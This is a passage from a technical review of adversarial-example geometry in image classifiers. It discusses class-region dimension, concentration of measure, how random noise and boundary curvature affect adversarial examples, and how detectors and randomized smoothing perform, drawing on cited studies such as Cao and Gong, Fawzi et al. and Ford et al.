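An estimate of zero doesn't mean that an image is safe from attack. Suppose that a flat boundary depends equally on all 784 pixels and that an attacker can reach it by changing each pixel by 0.05, half of the permitted change. The adversarial class fills half of the whole space but only about one part in 10^141 of the box of permitted changes, so the method reports zero. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss such cases and recommend it mainly for errors that arise by chance.

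Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, measured a different volume, that of a thin layer along the decision boundary, which is roughly proportional to the boundary's area. In convolutional networks, a smaller boundary was associated with higher accuracy. But the measure is poor at detecting pockets, because splitting a region into many small ones barely increases its surface area in high dimensions. Splitting a ball into a million equal balls with the same total volume makes the total surface area 100 times as large in three dimensions, but only 0.45% larger in 3,072.

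### The effective dimension of a class region

Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, measured whole class regions, at any distance from an image. They relied on the rule that two flat spaces usually meet if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the space around them. In three dimensions, for example, a random line nearly always meets a plane but nearly always misses another line.

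Fort and colleagues took random flat cuts through CIFAR-10 training images and searched each cut for an input that the network assigns to another chosen class. They then found the smallest number of dimensions, m, at which the search typically reached a probability of 50% for that class. The region's effective dimension is 3,072 − m. For a ResNet-20, every class had an effective dimension above 3,000, so fewer than 72 random directions were enough to reach any class.

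A region's effective dimension depends on how wide it looks from the starting image. Even a tiny ball in this space has all 3,072 dimensions in the ordinary sense, but a ball with a radius one tenth of the distance from the starting image to its centre has an effective dimension of only about 31. A half-space has an effective dimension of almost 3,072.

The high scores therefore show that a class isn't confined to one compact pocket far from the starting image. The class could still be in separate pieces, because a cut would also be likely to hit one of a great many pockets scattered on all sides. The scores rose with the amount of training data, and Fort and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that extra data may join disconnected pieces of a region.

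Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured dimension in another way. They started from images of random noise and changed each one until the network was more than 90% confident of a chosen class. From these images they computed the participation ratio,

(Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²,

where the λ_i are the variances of the images along perpendicular directions. The ratio is 1 if the images vary in only one direction and 3,072 if they vary equally in all of them. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network it was about 3,060, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. Salvatore and colleagues propose that each class fills so much of the space that every image is close to every class.

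This result may come partly from the starting points. Random noise varies equally in all 3,072 dimensions. If noise images need only slight changes to reach the chosen class, the altered images will vary almost as widely, even if each one lies in a separate pocket.

Salvatore and colleagues also calculated distances for a toy region shaped like an ellipsoid. As its dimension rises from very low to 3,072, the squared distance to it from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50, so the distance falls from about 22 to 7. Paiton and colleagues found adversarial examples within a distance of 0.25 for 98 of their 100 images, and 7 is 28 times that distance. Their images were photographs rather than random points, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that high dimension alone doesn't explain why the classes are so close.

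The two studies report opposite relationships between dimension and robustness, even though Stanislav Fort and Surya Ganguli worked on both. In the 2022 study, networks that were more robust to noise and other image corruptions had class regions of higher dimension, whereas in the 2026 study of 18 networks, those that were more robust to attacks had regions of lower dimension. These results can both be true because the studies measured dimension differently and tested different kinds of robustness.

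### How a tiny set can be close to almost everything

In a high-dimensional space, errors can lie close to most inputs while filling little volume. Suppose points are spread evenly over a sphere of radius √d in d dimensions, and a classifier is wrong only on a cap that covers a millionth of the surface.

In 3,072 dimensions, the first coordinate of a random point follows almost exactly a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The cap can therefore consist of all points whose first coordinate is above about 4.75. Half of all points have a first coordinate above 0, so half of them lie within about 4.8 of the cap, and 99% lie within about 7.1. Two random points are typically 78 apart. The effect grows with the number of dimensions:

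| Dimensions | Median distance to the cap, as a share of the typical distance between two points |
|---|---|
| 3 | about 100% |
| 784 | 12% |
| 3,072 | 6% |
| 150,528 | 0.9% |

By the isoperimetric inequality, of all sets that cover a millionth of the sphere, a cap is within a given distance of the fewest points. The argument therefore holds for a million scattered specks as well as for one broad cap. It can explain why errors are close to most inputs, but it gives no reason to think the errors form pockets rather than broad regions.

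Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, review the theorems that researchers have built on it. Justin Gilmer and colleagues began with data on two spheres that share a centre. Ali Shafahi and colleagues later covered classes spread over the cube of all possible images, with every coordinate between 0 and 1. If the classifier gives a class less than half of the cube, a random member of that class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε, with probability at least

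1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε),

where U is the highest density of the class anywhere in the cube. For a class spread evenly over the whole cube, U is 1, and the probability for ε = 1 is at least 99.3%. This holds in any number of dimensions, although the diagonal of the cube is 55 units long for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet.

### Whether real images are spread out enough

The formula's weak point is U, which would be 2^3072 for CIFAR-10 if the images of a class evenly filled a smaller cube with sides half as long. The formula would then guarantee nothing for changes shorter than about 26 units, even though two random points in the full cube are only about 23 apart. Natural photographs probably occupy a much smaller part of the full cube than the smaller cube does.

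Pal and colleagues made the objection precise by proving that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its probability in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. Theorems showing that adversarial examples are inevitable don't apply to such a class, though having one doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether real images meet this condition. They shrank high-resolution photographs to various smaller sizes to vary the number of inputs while keeping the same scenes. As the number of inputs grew, the volume each class occupied shrank exponentially, contrary to what most of the theorems assume. Attacks still became easier. The change needed for a given success rate fell steadily as resolution rose, in both standard networks and networks designed to be more robust.

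Tanay and Griffin, in contrast, found that the change needed per pixel stayed the same when they enlarged MNIST digits. They used linear classifiers, though, and enlarging a digit adds no new detail.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also found that attacks that had to produce one particular wrong label needed only slightly larger changes to the image than attacks that could produce any wrong label. The gap narrowed as resolution rose. High-resolution photographs therefore tend to be close to the regions of many wrong classes, at similar distances from each. It is not known whether this comes from the combination of high-dimensional geometry and the distribution of images, or from the design of the networks.

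## What random noise around an adversarial example reveals

A decision region can be connected and extend in many directions but still be narrow around a particular adversarial example. The most direct way to find out what surrounds the example is to add random noise to it many times and count how often the original label comes back. A slightly bent boundary can produce a high return rate, as an island can, so a high rate alone doesn't show that the example is on an island.

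### What flat and bent boundaries predict

Suppose an adversarial example lies a distance t past a flat boundary. We add an independent random number to each of its d coordinates, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Movement along the boundary makes no difference. The movement at right angles to it also has standard deviation s, however large d is, and the original label returns if this movement carries the image back by more than t. The return rate is therefore

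Φ(−t/s),

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. This is always less than one half.

A tiny pocket gives a very different result. In 3,072 dimensions, the length of the noise is almost always close to s√d, which is about 1.1 for s = 0.02. If the pocket is a ball of radius 0.5 with the example at its center, nearly every noisy copy lands outside it, and the return rate is close to 100%.

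Now let the boundary bend slightly around the adversarial side. Write k for the mean curvature with its sign reversed, so that k is positive where the boundary wraps around the adversarial class. (The curvature itself is negative there, because the boundary bends away from the original image.) A sideways step of length v raises the boundary by about kv²/2 towards the adversarial side. Noise steps sideways in d − 1 directions at once, with an average squared step of s² in each, so the total rise is about s²(d − 1)k/2. The original label returns if the noisy copy ends up below the raised boundary, which happens with probability

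Φ( s(d − 1)k/2 − t/s ).

If d = 3,072, s = 0.02, k = 0.05 and t = 0.01, the first term is 1.54 and the second is 0.5, so about 85% of the noisy copies return to the original class, compared with 31% for a flat boundary. Yet a sphere with a bend of 0.05 has a radius of 20, about 18 times the length of the noise, so the boundary would look almost straight in a slice as wide as the length of the noise.

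| Noise per coordinate, s | Length of the noise | Return rate, flat boundary | Return rate, k = 0.05 | Return rate, middle of a ball of radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.28 | 2% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0.55 | 16% | 41% | 100% |
| 0.02 | 1.11 | 31% | 85% | 100% |
| 0.04 | 2.22 | 40% | 99.8% | 100% |

The return rate measures how enclosed an adversarial example is at the distance the noise travels, but it does not show whether the example's region is in one piece. For instance, the adversarial class could fill the inside of an endless bowl. This region is in one piece, because a straight line within it joins any two of its points, yet an example near the bottom would still be in a pocket.

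The formula is a second-order approximation that uses only the slope and bend of the boundary near the example and ignores random variation in the total rise. In a network of rectified units, the boundary consists of flat pieces, so k must represent the average bend over the distance the noise covers. Corners between classes can also raise the return rate. For example, the adversarial class may fill only a quarter of the nearby space where two flat boundaries meet at right angles.

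### Noise as strong as the attack

Tabacof and Valle (2015) ran the earliest systematic test in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*. They made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers: a linear one and a convolutional network for MNIST, and OverFeat, an ImageNet network. They then made 100 noisy copies of each image at every noise level and checked how the classifier labeled them. The variance of the noise ranged from 1/32 to 32 times that of the adversarial change.

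The noise had to be considerably stronger than the original adversarial change, especially on ImageNet, before every copy left the adversarial class. The researchers concluded that adversarial images are not isolated points, although the unaltered images withstood far more noise.

This result rules out specks much smaller than the adversarial change, but the region need not be broad to produce it. OverFeat's input has 146,523 coordinates, so when the noise is as long as the adversarial change, its component towards the boundary is typically only about 1/383 of its length. If an attack goes past a flat boundary by 1% of the length of the change, noise of that length restores the original label about once in 16,000 tries. The adversarial label would also persist in a large pocket at that noise level.

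Tabacof and Valle also gave the noise the same mean as the adversarial change, so any nonzero mean moved each noisy copy a little further in the attack's direction.

Another of their observations is harder to explain with a flat boundary. In almost all the ImageNet experiments, the 100 copies either all kept their label or all changed it. If the adversarial example lay just past a single flat boundary, noise should change the label of no more than about half the copies. A bent boundary can produce an all-or-nothing result because the bend's effect grows with the number of input coordinates, and OverFeat's input has nearly 50 times as many as a CIFAR-10 network's.

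### Restoring labels by vote

*Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification* (Cao and Gong, 2017) based a defence on the return rate. Cao and Gong used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for very small changes, to make nine altered versions of an MNIST image of a 0, each of which a network gave a different wrong label. Around each version, they drew 10,000 random images that differed from it by at most 0.3 per pixel. For most of the nine, the network labelled a majority of these random images "0".

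Their region-based classifier replaces the network's label with a vote among 1,000 such samples. They chose the largest box that didn't lower accuracy on ordinary images, which allowed changes of 0.3 per pixel on MNIST and 0.02 on CIFAR-10. The table shows how often attacks made against the original network succeeded:

| Attack | MNIST, no vote | MNIST, vote | CIFAR-10, no vote | CIFAR-10, vote |
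|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, chosen wrong label | 100% | 0.2% | 100% | 2.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner, any wrong label | 100% | 19% | 100% | 16% |
| Fast gradient sign, chosen wrong label | 38% | 11% | 72% | 50% |

On CIFAR-10, the noise was typically 0.64 long, more than three times the average length of the changes Carlini–Wagner attacks made to reach a chosen label. If the boundary were flat, the adversarial class would keep a slight majority, and the vote would fail. The attacks' low success rates therefore mean that the boundary usually curves around the adversarial side, or that several classes meet there.

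But a vote can succeed with a return rate only slightly above 50%. The Carlini–Wagner attack stops almost exactly at the boundary, so t is close to zero and even a slight bend can decide the vote. At this noise level, a bend of k = 0.005 gives a return rate of 53.5%, which wins a vote among 1,000 samples about 99% of the time. A successful vote could therefore come from either a deep pocket or a nearly flat boundary.

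He and colleagues followed 1,000 random directions from each CIFAR-10 image, and 784 directions both forwards and backwards from each MNIST image, until the label changed. Around a typical Carlini–Wagner example, a small step in nearly every direction led back to the original class. A flat boundary would not allow this, because only one of any two opposite directions can cross it. The distances are rough, however, because on CIFAR-10 He and colleagues checked the label only every 0.43 units, more than twice the average distance from these examples to the original images.

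### Which way the boundary bends

If noise returns most minimal adversarial examples to their original class, the boundary should bend away from natural images. Fawzi and colleagues measured the boundary's curvature in two CIFAR-10 networks, LeNet and NiN, at the boundary points nearest to 1,000 images. Most of the principal curvatures were close to zero, and the rest had both signs but were clearly skewed towards negative values. Paiton and colleagues found the same tendency in ordinary networks.

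The 2017 version of the paper seems to contradict itself on the sign of the curvature. Its text gives a negative average curvature near natural images and a positive one near adversarial images, but its table lists positive curvature for 97% of the natural images and negative curvature for 96% of the adversarial ones on LeNet. The 2018 version by Fawzi and colleagues still reports a bias towards negative curvature and explains that the sign depends on the normal vector and the data point. *Geometry of adversarial robustness of deep networks* (Moosavi Dezfooli, 2019) repeats both the 2017 text and the table.

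The table and the text seem to conflict, probably because the sign of F changes partway through the paper. The paper first defines F as the score of an image's own class minus that of a neighbouring class, but the detector described below subtracts them the other way round, which reverses the sign of every curvature. If the table follows the first definition and the text follows the second, both describe a boundary that bends away from natural images and wraps around adversarial ones. In the convention used here, that is negative curvature and positive k.

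A boundary can bend away from the natural images on both of its sides because, as Moosavi Dezfooli points out, natural images are so sparse that two of them never lie opposite each other across the same piece of boundary. Each image can therefore have its own bulge of a neighbouring class pointing towards it.

The strongly curved directions are also similar from image to image. Fawzi and colleagues found 200 such directions from 100 training images and checked them on new ones. On LeNet, the part of an adversarial change along these directions has 64% of the change's length, compared with 25% for random noise and 10% for the difference between two natural images. Noise confined to these directions caused many more errors than noise at right angles to them. Ordinary noise spreads evenly over all directions, so it mostly moves an image in ways that have little effect on its classification.

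The detector estimates how the score differences curve at the image along random directions, then averages the curvature over directions and classes. If the average suggests that the boundary wraps around the image, the detector flags the image as adversarial and guesses that the original label was the class with the strongest effect. With the smallest possible perturbations on ImageNet, it was over 95% accurate for GoogLeNet at the best threshold. It recovered the right label for 92% of the altered images on GoogLeNet, 88% on CaffeNet and 74% on VGG-19.

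Accuracy fell when Fawzi and colleagues made the same perturbations two or five times as long. We would expect this if the enclosed places are close to the boundary and the adversarial region widens beyond them.

### Examples that noise does not restore

If adversarial examples lay in pockets of a fixed size, they would be enclosed wherever an attack put them. He et al. tested how easily an attack can avoid such pockets. Their OptMargin attack looks for one small change that fools the network on both the image and 19 copies of it shifted in random directions.

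| Share of images that a vote among 100 noisy copies labels correctly | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 99% | 93% |
| Carlini–Wagner examples | 95% | 71% |
| OptMargin examples | 1% | 5% |

On CIFAR-10, the OptMargin changes had an average L2 length of about 0.25, compared with 0.18 for the Carlini–Wagner changes, so an extra 0.07 was enough to reach points where noise of length 0.64 usually fails to restore the label. The noisy copies may fall into several wrong classes, so this doesn't give the width of any single class's region. On MNIST, the changes had to be about twice as long. In both datasets, points that are not enclosed by the original class lie very near points that are.

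*The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) studied adversarial examples made with projected gradient descent, an attack that takes repeated gradient steps and uses much of the permitted change instead of stopping at the decision boundary. On the line from the natural image to the adversarial one, the label changed 43% of the way along on average. The adversarial images were 0.37 from the nearest boundary and the natural ones were 0.27 from it, so the adversarial images were slightly deeper inside their region.

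When Roth and colleagues added noise to these adversarial images, the probability of the original class at first rose faster than that of any other class, but it never became the highest. The formula suggests that this is because, with t = 0.37 and a bend of 0.05, the return rate reaches one half only at s = 0.07, when the noise is nearly four units long. Noise that large may damage the picture too much for the network to recognise it.

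They also plotted the average probability of the original class on planes containing the adversarial direction and a random one. The adversarial image lay in a cone of low probability, with higher values on either side. They describe it as statistically "surrounded" by the natural class. This is compatible with the failure to restore the label, because the plot shows average probabilities and not which class the classifier predicts. A cone widens with distance from its tip, which would explain why noise restores the label more easily for examples near the tip than for those further in.

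Even when noise doesn't change the label, it can raise the original class's score relative to the predicted class's. Roth and colleagues add noise to an image many times and measure how much each other class's score rises, on average, relative to the predicted class's. They flag the image if a rise is unusually large compared with clean images for the same pair of classes. On three CIFAR-10 networks, this method detected between 93.8% and 99.1% of the adversarial images and falsely flagged 0.2% to 1.4% of the clean ones. On five ImageNet networks, it detected more than 99% of the adversarial images.

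If the scores were linear, noise would not change the difference between them on average. To second order, the average change in that difference is s²/2 times the sum of its second derivatives. The test by Roth and colleagues therefore measures nearly the same curvature as the curvature detector. Neither method requires the adversarial example to be on an island.

### Noise around the original image

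We can also look at the boundary from the other side. If a flat boundary lies at distance δ from a natural image, noise causes errors at a rate μ = Φ(−δ/s), so

δ = −s · Φ⁻¹(μ).

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses this relation to test whether adversarial examples are closer to an image than the error rate in noise would suggest. If the noise has standard deviation s = 0.1 and the error rate is 1%, the nearest error should be 0.23 away from the image. On CIFAR-10, the noise vector is about 5.5 units long, more than 20 times that distance.

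For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and compared it with the length of the shortest successful attack they could find. They tested networks trained on ordinary or noisy images, for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. For most images, the relationship between the two measurements was close to that expected for a flat decision boundary. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further away than predicted.

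This limits how far the bend can extend. If the boundary bends around the adversarial class, errors in noise become rarer, and their rate is Φ(−δ/s − s(d − 1)k/2). If the bend of 0.05 continued over the whole distance, the 1% error rate in the CIFAR-10 example would fall to about 10^−23. The boundary can therefore bulge towards an image at its nearest point, but over several units it must level out or bend both ways about equally. An attack that minimizes the change to the image will tend to find the bulges, so the boundary near the adversarial examples it finds is not typical of the whole boundary.

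Ford and colleagues also measured the distance from noisy images to the nearest error. For a given error rate, this distance is longest when the errors fill a half-space. With noise of standard deviation s = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, the median distance to a single half-space is 0.23. If the same 1% were divided among 100 half-spaces in perpendicular directions, the median would be about 0.13. Dividing it among many small specks would generally shorten the distance too. In the five networks they tested, the measured distances were close to the maximum that a half-space would give.

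This is some of the best evidence that the errors found with random noise belong to a few broad regions. Its weakness is that the distances come from an attack, so they would be too large if the attack missed tiny regions of error.

Slices show the same pattern. Each one passes through a clean image, an error from random noise and an error from an attack. In the two main examples, both errors lie in one connected area with a nearly straight edge. In the ImageNet example, a photograph of a panda, noise with s = 0.08 produced the label "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. At that rate, a flat boundary would be 0.246 from the photograph, and the attack found an error at 0.189. In the CIFAR-10 example, the attack found an error at 0.159. Ford and colleagues give a predicted distance of 0.081 for that example, but their formula yields 0.115 for the error rate they list.

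### Detection and smoothing

A detector that looks for enclosed examples works best on attacks that barely cross the boundary. He and colleagues trained a small network to recognise adversarial examples from the distances to the boundary in many directions and the classes found there. The network learned features specific to the attack it was trained on, not a property of all adversarial examples. After training on Carlini–Wagner examples, it missed 74% of the OptMargin examples on MNIST and 57% on CIFAR-10. Training it on OptMargin examples reduced the misses to 7% and 5%, with false alarms on 10% and 8% of unaltered images.

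Roth and colleagues tested their detector against an attacker who averaged each step over 100 noisy copies of the input. Detection on CIFAR-10 fell to between 71% and 81%. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) and *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describe how detectors of this kind have failed against attacks designed to evade them.

Smoothing defences classify each input by a vote over the classifier's outputs on noisy copies of it. The vote can remove pockets smaller than the noise, but it does not move a flat boundary. If the boundary bends slightly, the vote moves it away from the image by about s²(d − 1)k/2, which is 0.03 for the values in the first worked example. Voting would be a powerful defence if most adversarial examples were in tiny pockets, but the small extra change that OptMargin needed on CIFAR-10 suggests that voting usually helps much less than that.

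Smoothing can also provide a guarantee, but that depends on the noise around the original image. Suppose the correct class gets a share p of all noisy copies of an image, with normally distributed noise. It then keeps its majority at every point closer than

s · Φ⁻¹(p).

This holds for decision regions of any shape, with or without islands, and it covers every attack within that distance. (In practice, the defender has to estimate p from samples, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.)

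The guarantee is useful only if the noise is strong. With p = 99.9% and the noise per coordinate that Cao and Gong used in their CIFAR-10 vote, the guarantee covers only changes shorter than 0.036. Covering the average OptMargin change of 0.25 would require s = 0.08. Noise that strong moves each image by about 4.5 units, and the network would have to label 99.9% of the noisy copies correctly. Training on noisy images helps the network do this, and Ford and colleagues found that it also moved the nearest errors farther away.
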